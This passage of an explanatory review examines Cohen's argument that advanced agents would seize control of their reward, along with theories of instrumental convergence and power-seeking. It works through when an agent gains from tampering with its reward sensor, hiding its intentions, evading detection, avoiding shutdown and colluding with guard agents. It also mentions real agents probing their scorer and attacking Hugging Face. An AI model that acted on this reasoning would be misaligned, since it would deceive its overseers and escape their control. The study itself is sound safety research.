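Suppose the robot gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1. More cleaning will not change this, because both hypotheses predict the same results. Covering the sensor once settles the question. If the robot receives a reward of 1, Bayes' rule gives

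P(proximal | reward of 1) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 1

If the robot has T rounds left and always cleans, it earns 0.8T on average. If it covers the sensor in the first round and then takes whichever action has turned out better, it earns 0.8(T − 1) if the distal hypothesis is right and T if the proximal one is. The average, weighted by the robot's probabilities, is

0.9 × 0.8(T − 1) + 0.1 × T = 0.82T − 0.72

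This is more than 0.8T when T is greater than 36. In general, let p be the probability of the proximal hypothesis, c the reward the test loses if the distal hypothesis is right, and g the gain per round from interference if the proximal one is right. The test pays when the horizon is longer than

T* = (1 − p)c / (pg)

Here c is 0.8 and g is 0.2. The horizon depends strongly on p:

| Probability of the proximal hypothesis | Horizon at which the test breaks even |
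|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 rounds |
| 0.1 | 36 rounds |
| 0.01 | 396 rounds |
| One in a billion | About 4 billion rounds |

With p = 0.1, a robot that counts only its next five rewards would expect 3.38 from testing and 4 from cleaning, so it would clean. A short horizon therefore blocks the argument, because the robot may know exactly how to run the test and still have no reason to run it.

A short horizon doesn't prevent interference that requires no sacrifice of immediate reward. Suppose the robot can clean the floor and cover the sensor in the same round. It then earns 0.8 if the distal hypothesis is right and 1 if the proximal one is, an average of 0.82. Even a myopic robot would do this, since cleaning alone earns 0.8. If the robot can see the floor, it can also test the distal hypothesis without giving up any reward, because a reward for a floor that is still dirty would refute that hypothesis.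 A short horizon therefore prevents only interference that lowers reward now and raises it later, of which taking over the world would be an extreme case.

A longer horizon gives the robot more to gain from testing, but also more to lose. Suppose the designers catch the robot testing with probability q and switch it off for good. Suppose also, in the robot's favour, that they never catch it afterwards. Over a very long horizon, testing earns about 0.82(1 − q) per round, so it beats cleaning only if q is below about 2.4 per cent. A riskier test isn't worthwhile, however long the horizon. The robot would need a test that people don't notice or don't mind, or to wait until they could no longer stop it.

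### The six assumptions

Cohen lists the paper's assumptions and defends each one in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The assumptions require quite different capabilities.

| Assumption | What it requires | Could a weaker learner meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | Thinking of explanations for its reward | In one room, if it can represent the sensor |
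| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them | Planning that takes account of what a test would reveal | Yes, with few hypotheses |
| 3. It has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis | A model in which sensors and computers are easy to represent | Yes, depending on its design and experience |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little | Access to a cheap test | Yes, if a cloth is within reach |
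| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | A wide range of actions | Only for small achievements |
| 6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one if winning is possible | Outwitting people who resist | No |

#### Forming hypotheses

Cohen and colleagues defend assumption 1 with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. They argue that the agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at working out what causes the depression and what might relieve it. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen adds that if people can think of a possible explanation for an agent's reward, a very advanced agent should think of it too.

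The main objection, from the dispute between Turner and Cohen, is that a competent agent need not try to find the source of its reward. Turner's comparison with evolution seems to support this. Cohen replies that evolution selects only on what really happens, so it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate such a situation in advance and favour policies that would do well in it. This answers the comparison with evolution if developers train agents on simulated situations that include chances to interfere with reward.

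#### Deciding what to learn

The cleaning robot's calculation is short, so even a weak learner could meet assumption 2 in a small world. But in the open world, an agent would have to estimate what it might learn from many possible experiments and choose among them.

The best objection comes from Cohen's own design for an advanced agent that violates the assumption, which shows that an agent can be competent without testing everything worth testing. He answers that somebody has to build such an agent on purpose, and that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably lead to agents that plan rationally about what to learn. He allows for some accidental exceptions, because developers often train agents to stay close to human behaviour for other reasons, but he expects this practice to become much less useful once agents outperform people.

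#### Taking the proximal hypothesis seriously

The proximal hypothesis may be too complicated for an agent to consider, as it is for the chess program that has only seen boards. Developers can also get useful work from agents in small artificial worlds. AlphaTensor, for instance, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which requires no model of the Earth.

Cohen replies that somebody first had to notice that this small problem was worth solving. An agent advanced enough to be dangerous would be better than people at finding such problems, so operators with real-world aims would have little reason to confine it to solving one. He also argues that an agent that dismisses a reasonable hypothesis without evidence is dogmatic, and that dogmatic agents will be less competent in general.

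The reply about dogmatism is weaker. A bias against one hypothesis needn't make an agent closed-minded about anything else. If designers could reduce the probability of the proximal hypothesis to one in a billion without changing the agent's other beliefs, the cleaning robot would need about four billion rounds to justify a test, and it would clean just as well in the meantime. Nobody has shown how to do this for an agent that needs to understand cameras and computers for its work.

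#### Finding a cheap test

Operators might try to make every test the agent could run difficult or risky. Cohen answers that anyone who claims they can do this must prove it for every test a brilliant agent could think of. His answer is persuasive about the effort a test takes, but people can also raise the risk that the agent is switched off by watching it closely. The agent then needs a test that takes little effort and is hard to notice.

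Cohen later noticed that the argument also assumes that a test is possible, which he had not stated separately. He treats an impossible test as one with infinite cost, so assumption 4 covers it.

#### Being able to do it

Nobody can list the steps by which an agent would gain lasting control of its reward, so the argument relies on Assumption 5, under which people who think such control is impossible have to show why. They can sometimes do this. For example, if an agent can only display text to one person in a sealed room, there may be a good theoretical argument that it can't affect anything outside. Cohen agrees, but he doubts that many developers would accept such inconvenient restrictions unless the law required them.

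#### Beating people who resist

An interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that this is hard, but thinks a very advanced agent would easily outwit people in a contest over resources and infrastructure.

People might use other advanced agents as guards. Cohen replies that the guards would also take control of their own rewards if they could. The most advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they stayed out of its way, and they would have no reason to refuse. Designers could instead reward a guard only for thwarting the other agent, but Cohen thinks the balance between the two agents would be unstable. For example, if both act by advising people, the one that loses people's trust loses nearly all its influence.

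His reply assumes that the guards also plan far ahead. A guard that counts only reward in the next hour would not accept an offer of permanent reward, because the offer is worth nothing to it. However, guards with such short horizons might not be capable enough to stop a more advanced agent.

#### Where Cohen expects the argument to fail

Cohen's estimates, which he deliberately makes more hopeful than his real opinion, show which assumptions he considers least secure. He supposes that at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid his assumptions. He then gives a 40 per cent chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40 per cent of the agents, a 30 per cent chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35 per cent. He gives only a 10 per cent chance that each of these agents violates at least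 one assumption. After adding the chances that laws or other interventions prevent the danger, he puts the probability of survival at no more than 61 per cent. These are personal judgements, and a reader who doubts assumption 3 could reach a very different total.

### What "advanced" is needed for

Cohen defines a sufficiently advanced AI as one capable of taking over the world. He writes that merely human-level AI would not threaten human survival, except by helping people build something more advanced.

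This definition matters mainly for the last two assumptions. An agent that can take over the world can, by definition, beat the people who would resist. Cohen says assumption 6 is effectively just the assumption that such an agent is a coherent idea. Whether anyone will ever build one is a separate question, and he thinks doing so could conceivably take another 80 years.

The early steps require much less capability. Assumption 1 requires human-level hypotheses, which is below Cohen's threshold for "advanced". In its one room, the robot that considers two hypotheses can form the proximal hypothesis and test it with a cloth. The robot with a table of average rewards covers its sensor without forming any hypothesis. The OpenAI agents that spent days investigating their scorer in July 2026 did something close to the early steps, though they were far from able to overcome all human resistance.

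An interviewer asked Cohen whether less advanced agents might cause smaller disasters for the same reasons. He doubted it, because an agent that can't take over the world gets switched off if it does anything that looks bad, so interference would be a poor way to earn reward in the long run. He is right about agents that foresee being switched off, but the table robot covers its sensor without foreseeing anything. Weak learners may therefore interfere because they can't predict the consequences, while an agent that can predict them may hold back until it is strong enough to avoid them.

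*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how such an agent would behave before it took control of its reward. It would hide its intentions, preserve itself and gather power until it had a workable plan. It might not even pursue reward during this time, except to avoid suspicion, because it could get so much more after a takeover. Designers who watched for reward-seeking could then find none. The agent would have to be more capable than the early steps of the argument require, because it would have to predict how people would interpret its behaviour over a long period.

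### Designs that avoid an assumption

Cohen's main use for the list of assumptions is to look for agents that break one of them.

An agent with a short horizon violates assumption 4, because even a small experiment uses up much of the time the agent cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards over the next hour. But if the agent could break the clock in an hour and a half, it might stop the hour from officially ending. The safe horizon therefore depends on how long it takes to break the clock.

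His *Boxed Myopic AI* combines a short horizon with a sealed room, and breaks assumption 5. A human operator enters the room, asks questions on a computer and rewards the answers. The agent counts only the rewards it gets before the door opens, and the session ends early if anything threatens the seal. It might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it has no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving. It can also learn from all its past sessions, because a short horizon limits only which future rewards it counts. The operator has to understand its answers and carry them out of the room, which limits how useful it can be.

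#### Pessimism

Cohen designed an agent to violate assumption 2. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts. For the cleaning robot, the worst case is 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for covering. A pessimistic robot therefore cleans and never runs the test, however long its horizon.

If the robot can clean and cover in the same round, the worst case is 0.8 with or without the cloth, so two hypotheses aren't enough to stop it from using the cloth. It also needs a third in which the cloth does some harm. Cohen's design includes so many hypotheses that almost any new plan looks bad under at least one. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act and learns from the result. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and Cohen expects it could do better.

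RAMBO, a more practical method, trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to choose actions with a high predicted reward, while the other learns a model of the world that predicts a low reward and still fits the data. Cohen thinks a larger version might plausibly be both safe and superhuman.

#### Staying close to human behaviour

An imitation learner, such as the robot that copies human cleaners, has no reason to seize control of anything. A *quantiliser* tries to do better by imitating a person on an unusually successful occasion, for instance by choosing from the best one per cent of what the person could have done.

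The danger comes from the learner's uncertainty. Suppose it gives a strange plan a probability of one in a million, only because it can't rule out that a person would try it. A quantiliser that picks from the best trillionth of the learner's distribution can then choose that plan, although no person would. Cohen proposes an imitation learner that asks for another demonstration when it is unsure, instead of giving every possible action some probability.

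#### Removing the test

An agent that knows it has stopped seeing its rewards can't test the two hypotheses, so it maximises the average of the rewards they predict, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. With the magic box, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and also work to raise the number on the box. A cleaning robot would also do both if it could do so in one round. This design therefore doesn't prevent interference. Cohen hopes the agent would also make the world good, because it can nearly maximise both quantities at once.

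In another design, from Everitt's doctoral thesis, the agent learns about its goal only from the rewards it would have received under a fixed, harmless policy. Following that policy never tests the hypotheses, so the agent stays uncertain between them. Cohen considers this the most likely to work of three published designs that limit what an agent can learn about its goal.

#### Designs that Cohen rejects

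Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that scores the future with its current reward function. Cohen objects that this agent can still gain by controlling the observations that go into the function. He adds that the proposed solution to this problem needs a complete model of the environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

He also rejects training an agent to avoid plans that alarm an overseer. Suppose designers never give a reward above 0.9, and use a tool that raises an alarm if the agent's model predicts a reward of 1. If they switch the agent off when the alarm sounds, they prevent a disaster. If they instead teach the agent to avoid the alarm, it can take control of its reward and give itself slightly less than 1.

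### From reward learners to long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues widened the claim in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that long-term planning agents in general, not only those that learn from reward, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. The distal and proximal hypotheses can't support all of this wider claim, because some long-term planners have goals that don't come from any signal. For those agents, the argument has to rely on the value of control to a planner, whatever its goal.

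The article also claims that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. For example, if the designers would catch the cleaning robot with a probability of more than 2.4 per cent, it cleans in every trial, and nobody can tell it from a robot that has never formed the proximal hypothesis. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, therefore stresses the need for rules about AI systems that nobody can safely test.

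The proposal is to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would have to decide which agents are capable enough for the ban to apply. If tests of behaviour are unreliable, regulators would have to rely on other evidence, such as how much computing power developers used to build an agent and how far ahead they trained it to plan.

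## What theories of instrumental behaviour assume about the agent

When an agent takes control of its reward signal, this is an example of *instrumental behaviour*, which means pursuing something because it helps to reach a further goal. Other examples are gathering resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Several theories predict such behaviour even when the agent's goal is unknown. None of them relies on Cohen's assumptions about how an agent tests explanations of its reward, but they differ widely in how capable the agent must be.

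### Agents that reason about means

Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to survive, keep its goal, improve its own thinking and acquire resources. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stay alive because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead.

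Theories of instrumental behaviour assume an agent that has a goal, can tell which means would serve it, and acts accordingly. A cleaning robot that wants clean floors would protect its power switch only if it knew about the switch, predicted that floors stay dirty once it is off, and cared about later rounds. A myopic robot, which cares only about the current round, would have no reason to protect the switch even if it had the same goal and knowledge.

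Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds in Bostrom's definition both the claim that power or resources would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also separates these claims, using himself as an example. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

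To predict that an agent will pursue power, we need to know the drawbacks, the chance of success and the alternatives. Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so expecting the drawbacks to be minor for a superintelligent agent already assumes something about its desires. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments that an agent will pursue power need an account of what it means to promote a goal, for example whether it means making success more probable.

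### Planning with strategic awareness

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explicitly assumes AI systems with three capabilities. They have *advanced capability*, meaning they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They make plans using models of the world. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people with reasonable accuracy.

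Planning and strategic awareness explain why a system would seek power, while advanced capability helps explain why it might succeed. A cleaning robot with a good model of its sensor can plan, but it lacks strategic awareness if it doesn't also model the people who could switch it off.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes Carlsmith as saying that power is, almost by definition, useful for accomplishing objectives. Carlsmith applies this to agents whose objectives are already problematic. His wider argument also has premises about whether people will build such agents, how hard it is to give them the right objectives, and whether their pursuit of power would end in catastrophe.

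### Agents that make the best choice

Mathematical models assume that the agent makes the best choice available, instead of using the broad idea of intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) model an environment divided into regions. As Tarsney describes it, the agent decides how to distribute resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources become available.

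Suppose an agent cares only about what it builds in one region, and another region holds ten units of material. If moving the material uses up two units, the agent gains eight by taking it, even if it is not hostile to the people who live there. If moving it uses up ten or more, the agent leaves it there. Predicting whether the agent will take the material therefore depends on the rules of the environment as well as on the agent.

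*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, contains the best-known theorems. They concern optimal policies in a Markov decision process, for many possible reward functions. Thorstad explains their definition of power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the value of following the best policy from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

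For example, an agent can go left into a room and stay there for good, or go right into a hall. From the hall it can go on to either of two other rooms, or stay. Each of the four places gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The left room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

One of the theorems covers choices like this, where the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other. If we swap the rewards between places in every possible way, the side with more options is optimal at least as often as the other. There are 24 ways to rank the four places by reward. A very far-sighted agent compares the left room with the best of the other three places, so it goes right under 18 of the 24 rankings. An agent that counts only the next reward compares the left room with the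 hall, so it goes right under 12, or half, and has no tendency towards the side with more power. The theorem still holds for this agent, because the side with more options is optimal as often as the other.

If the left room is permanent shutdown, the same reasoning implies that far-sighted optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that moving towards more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, because it can be a detour.

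The theorems don't specify how an agent finds its policy. In training, an agent can learn to avoid shutdown by trial and error, as SARSA and A2C learned to avoid interruption, because the designers restart it afterwards. Outside training, an agent's first shutdown may be permanent, in which case it can't learn from the experience. To avoid that shutdown, it has to predict the result or rely on a habit from training.

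### The counting argument

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency doesn't require optimal choices. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If no two of these three outcomes are equally good, they can be ranked in six ways. For each ranking, the table shows what is chosen by a *maximiser*, which picks the best outcome, and a *minimiser*, which picks the worst.

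| Best | Middle | Worst | Maximiser goes | Minimiser goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Cherry | Apple | Left | Right |
| Death | Apple | Cherry | Left | Right |
| Cherry | Death | Apple | Right | Right |
| Cherry | Apple | Death | Right | Left |
| Apple | Death | Cherry | Right | Right |
| Apple | Cherry | Death | Right | Left |

The maximiser goes right under four of the six rankings, because two of the three outcomes are there. The minimiser, which always gets the outcome its ranking puts last, also goes right under four, as does an agent that always picks the middle outcome.

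Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* if changing its settings redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. Here the settings are the values of the outcomes. Whenever the maximiser goes left, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple makes it go right. Each ranking that makes it go left therefore has two counterparts that make it go right. With one outcome on the left and 99 on the right, the best outcome would be on the right in 99 per cent of rankings.

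An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random, regardless of their values, goes right two-thirds of the time, but one that chooses between left and right by tossing a coin goes right only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left, because that agent isn't retargetable.

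### Where competence comes in

A minimiser tends to go right just as a maximiser does, so going right is not evidence that an agent is good at getting what it values. But the agent does have to be able to reach the outcomes, and its choice has to depend on them in the right way.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a lot of exploration. DQN, an early deep version of Q-learning, does not learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for collecting items cannot make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may find a sword there. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, is probably more retargetable still. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this pattern holds more generally, because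 developers want algorithms they can train for many tasks.

Simple learners can also be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for a bandit learner that tries different first moves and then takes the one with the highest estimated reward. The cleaning robot with a table of averages works in a similar way. In the Pac-Man example, such a learner that has tried only death and the cherry will go right for three of the six rankings, so it doesn't tend to go either way until it has also tried the apple.

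The horizon can reverse the tendency, so a short-sighted agent may tend to act in ways that shorten its life. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If it optimises only the immediate rewards of these moves, one of the four deadly moves is best in 80 per cent of rankings. If it optimises a reward for what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, it tends to climb down, because a living player can reach far more different screens.

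### What the count leaves out

The four-in-six result is a count of possible rankings and doesn't measure how likely training is to produce each one. Thorstad objects that what an agent would do with its values swapped is little evidence of what it will do. He gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make the person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rankings that favour a crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one.

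The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the left side of the Pac-Man example contained ten ways of counting sheep instead of death, the best of the 12 outcomes would be on the left in ten out of 12 rankings. Designers could then keep agents harmless by adding enough harmless states. A defender of the theorems can reply that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally. Thorstad accepts this reply, but points out that it requires dropping the assumption that every way of assigning the values counts equally, which is also what makes shutdown look unlikely.

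The rewards used in training are also distinct from the goals of the trained agent, as Turner's essay on reward points out. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, so developers could still redirect it by changing the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the theorems to agents that learn their own goals.

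Counting the goals that would favour power still has some use if training doesn't reliably remove them. Tarsney explains that the argument for catastrophic risk needs the separate premise that developers can't be confident, before deploying an agent, that training has removed an undesirable tendency. If developers can reliably instil the goals they intend, it hardly matters how many other goals would favour power.

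Thorstad is optimistic about training. He told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons, which shows that it can recognise an unacceptable means. A simple program with a fixed objective could not do this. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical.

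Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't establish the claim that matters, that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. People want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Similarly, an agent may value its options but be unwilling to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

### How strong is the tendency?

Gallow avoids the problem of training by assuming, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if only one of them brings resources, because it might want anything.

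With three or more actions, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain result, two others each have two equally likely results, and no two actions share a result. If the agent's desires for all the results are independent draws from the same normal distribution, it picks the certain action about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. Gallow also proves that, in a one-off choice between n actions that never share a result, the agent has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of picking any given action. With three actions, each therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of being picked, so none has more than a 50 per cent chance.

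He finds a stronger bias towards actions that allow more choices later. If an agent can take one prize now or wait and choose among four others, the prize it likes best is among the four with probability 4/5. But actions that allow more choices can also be dangerous. Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If the game lasts at most five rounds, there are six plans, one for stopping at each round and one for never stopping. Five of them begin with roulette, so an agent that is equally likely to follow any plan will probably risk its life.

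Gallow also finds that agents tend to preserve their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly take the first prize. If it also cares whether its desires change, it compares the one result of changing them with the better of the two results of keeping them, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their desires, because abandoning a goal is not a mistake about the means to a goal the agent has. This objection matters less for Gallow's prediction, because his agent decides by its present desires before anything changes.

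Tarsney, responding partly to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad, is somewhat more favourable to the idea of convergence. He also assumes a rational agent with random preferences, but its preferences are only about final outcomes. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over those outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it also allows the agent to improve on each of the other position's distributions in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

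If an agent can either accept a tool and then choose between outcomes X and Y, or refuse the tool and get X, whether it accepts depends heavily on what it can care about.

- In Tarsney's model, X is the same outcome with or without the tool. The agent accepts the tool if it prefers Y and tosses a coin if it prefers X, so it accepts with probability 3/4.
- In Gallow's model, the agent may care how it got X, so there are three different results. Two of them involve the tool, and the agent accepts it with probability 2/3.

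Both models predict that the agent will probably accept the tool. But in Gallow's model, no position could be almost certain to attract the agent, because some agents will dislike having the tool. Tarsney recognises that an agent might be averse to seeking power. He suggests that, if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to power, so the overall tendency could remain.

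#### When neither position has more power

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position P, the agent can rule out one and leave the other three equally likely. In position Q, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

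| Agent | Expected utility in P | Expected utility in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which position gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

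This problem matters less for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that is close to the best possible position for any goal. But the agent still has to weigh the risk of trying. Suppose absolute power is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the agent's prospects without an attempt are worth 0.6. The agent should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its prospects were worth 0.1, the threshold would be 10 per cent. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world where nobody can hope for absolute power and attempts to gain power are risky.

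An agent can also gain power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way, and neither his results nor the counting argument establishes that this will be the case.

### Does one kind of intelligence carry the whole argument?

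Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses, a problem that a better estimate of the tendency would not solve. The standard argument combines the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say the first claim requires general intelligence, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, the argument's conclusion does not follow.

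Müller and Cannon think at least one of the premises is false if both use the same notion of intelligence. On their view, the general intelligence an agent needs to escape human control would also let it reflect on its goals. They accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

One reply is that an agent can reflect on its goals without giving them up. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might use its existing standards to evaluate whether paperclips matter, and conclude that they do. Another reply is that instrumental intelligence might be enough to defeat people. Chess programs beat people without evaluating whether chess is worth playing. But outsmarting people in the open world may require broader understanding, and it is uncertain whether an agent could have that understanding without revising its goals.

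The objection applies to arguments like Bostrom's, which infer danger from high intelligence. It doesn't affect the counting argument, which uses no notion of intelligence. But the counting argument doesn't show that an agent could overpower anyone either.

### The assumptions compared

The table lists what each theory or model assumes when it predicts instrumental behaviour. Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith describe the horizon less precisely than the mathematical models do, so their horizon entries are inferred from their arguments. None of the theories requires the agent to represent reward unless reward is its goal.

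| Theory or model | Goals | Foresight | Time horizon | Competence | Must the agent represent reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro; Bostrom | Almost any final goal | Sees which means serve the goal | Long enough for the means to pay off | High general or instrumental intelligence | No |
| Carlsmith | Objectives that conflict with what people want | Plans, and understands what power over people would bring | Long enough to gain power and use it | Beats the best people at some tasks that bring power | No |
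| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Preferences about what happens in each region | Takes account of how resources produce more resources | Several steps | Makes the best use of resources | No |
| *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | A reward function over states, which may exist only in the theorist's description | None specified, since the policy could come from trial and error | Any, but the tendency can vanish if it is short | Optimal | No |
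| Turner and Tadepalli | None, only settings that can redirect the choice | None required | Long enough to include the outcomes that matter | Can reach the outcomes, but need not choose well | No |
| Gallow | Random desires about everything that happens | Knows the probable results of each action | Includes later choices, for the bias towards options | Perfectly rational | No |
| Tarsney | Random preferences about final outcomes | Knows what each position makes possible | Up to the final outcome | Maximises expected utility | No |
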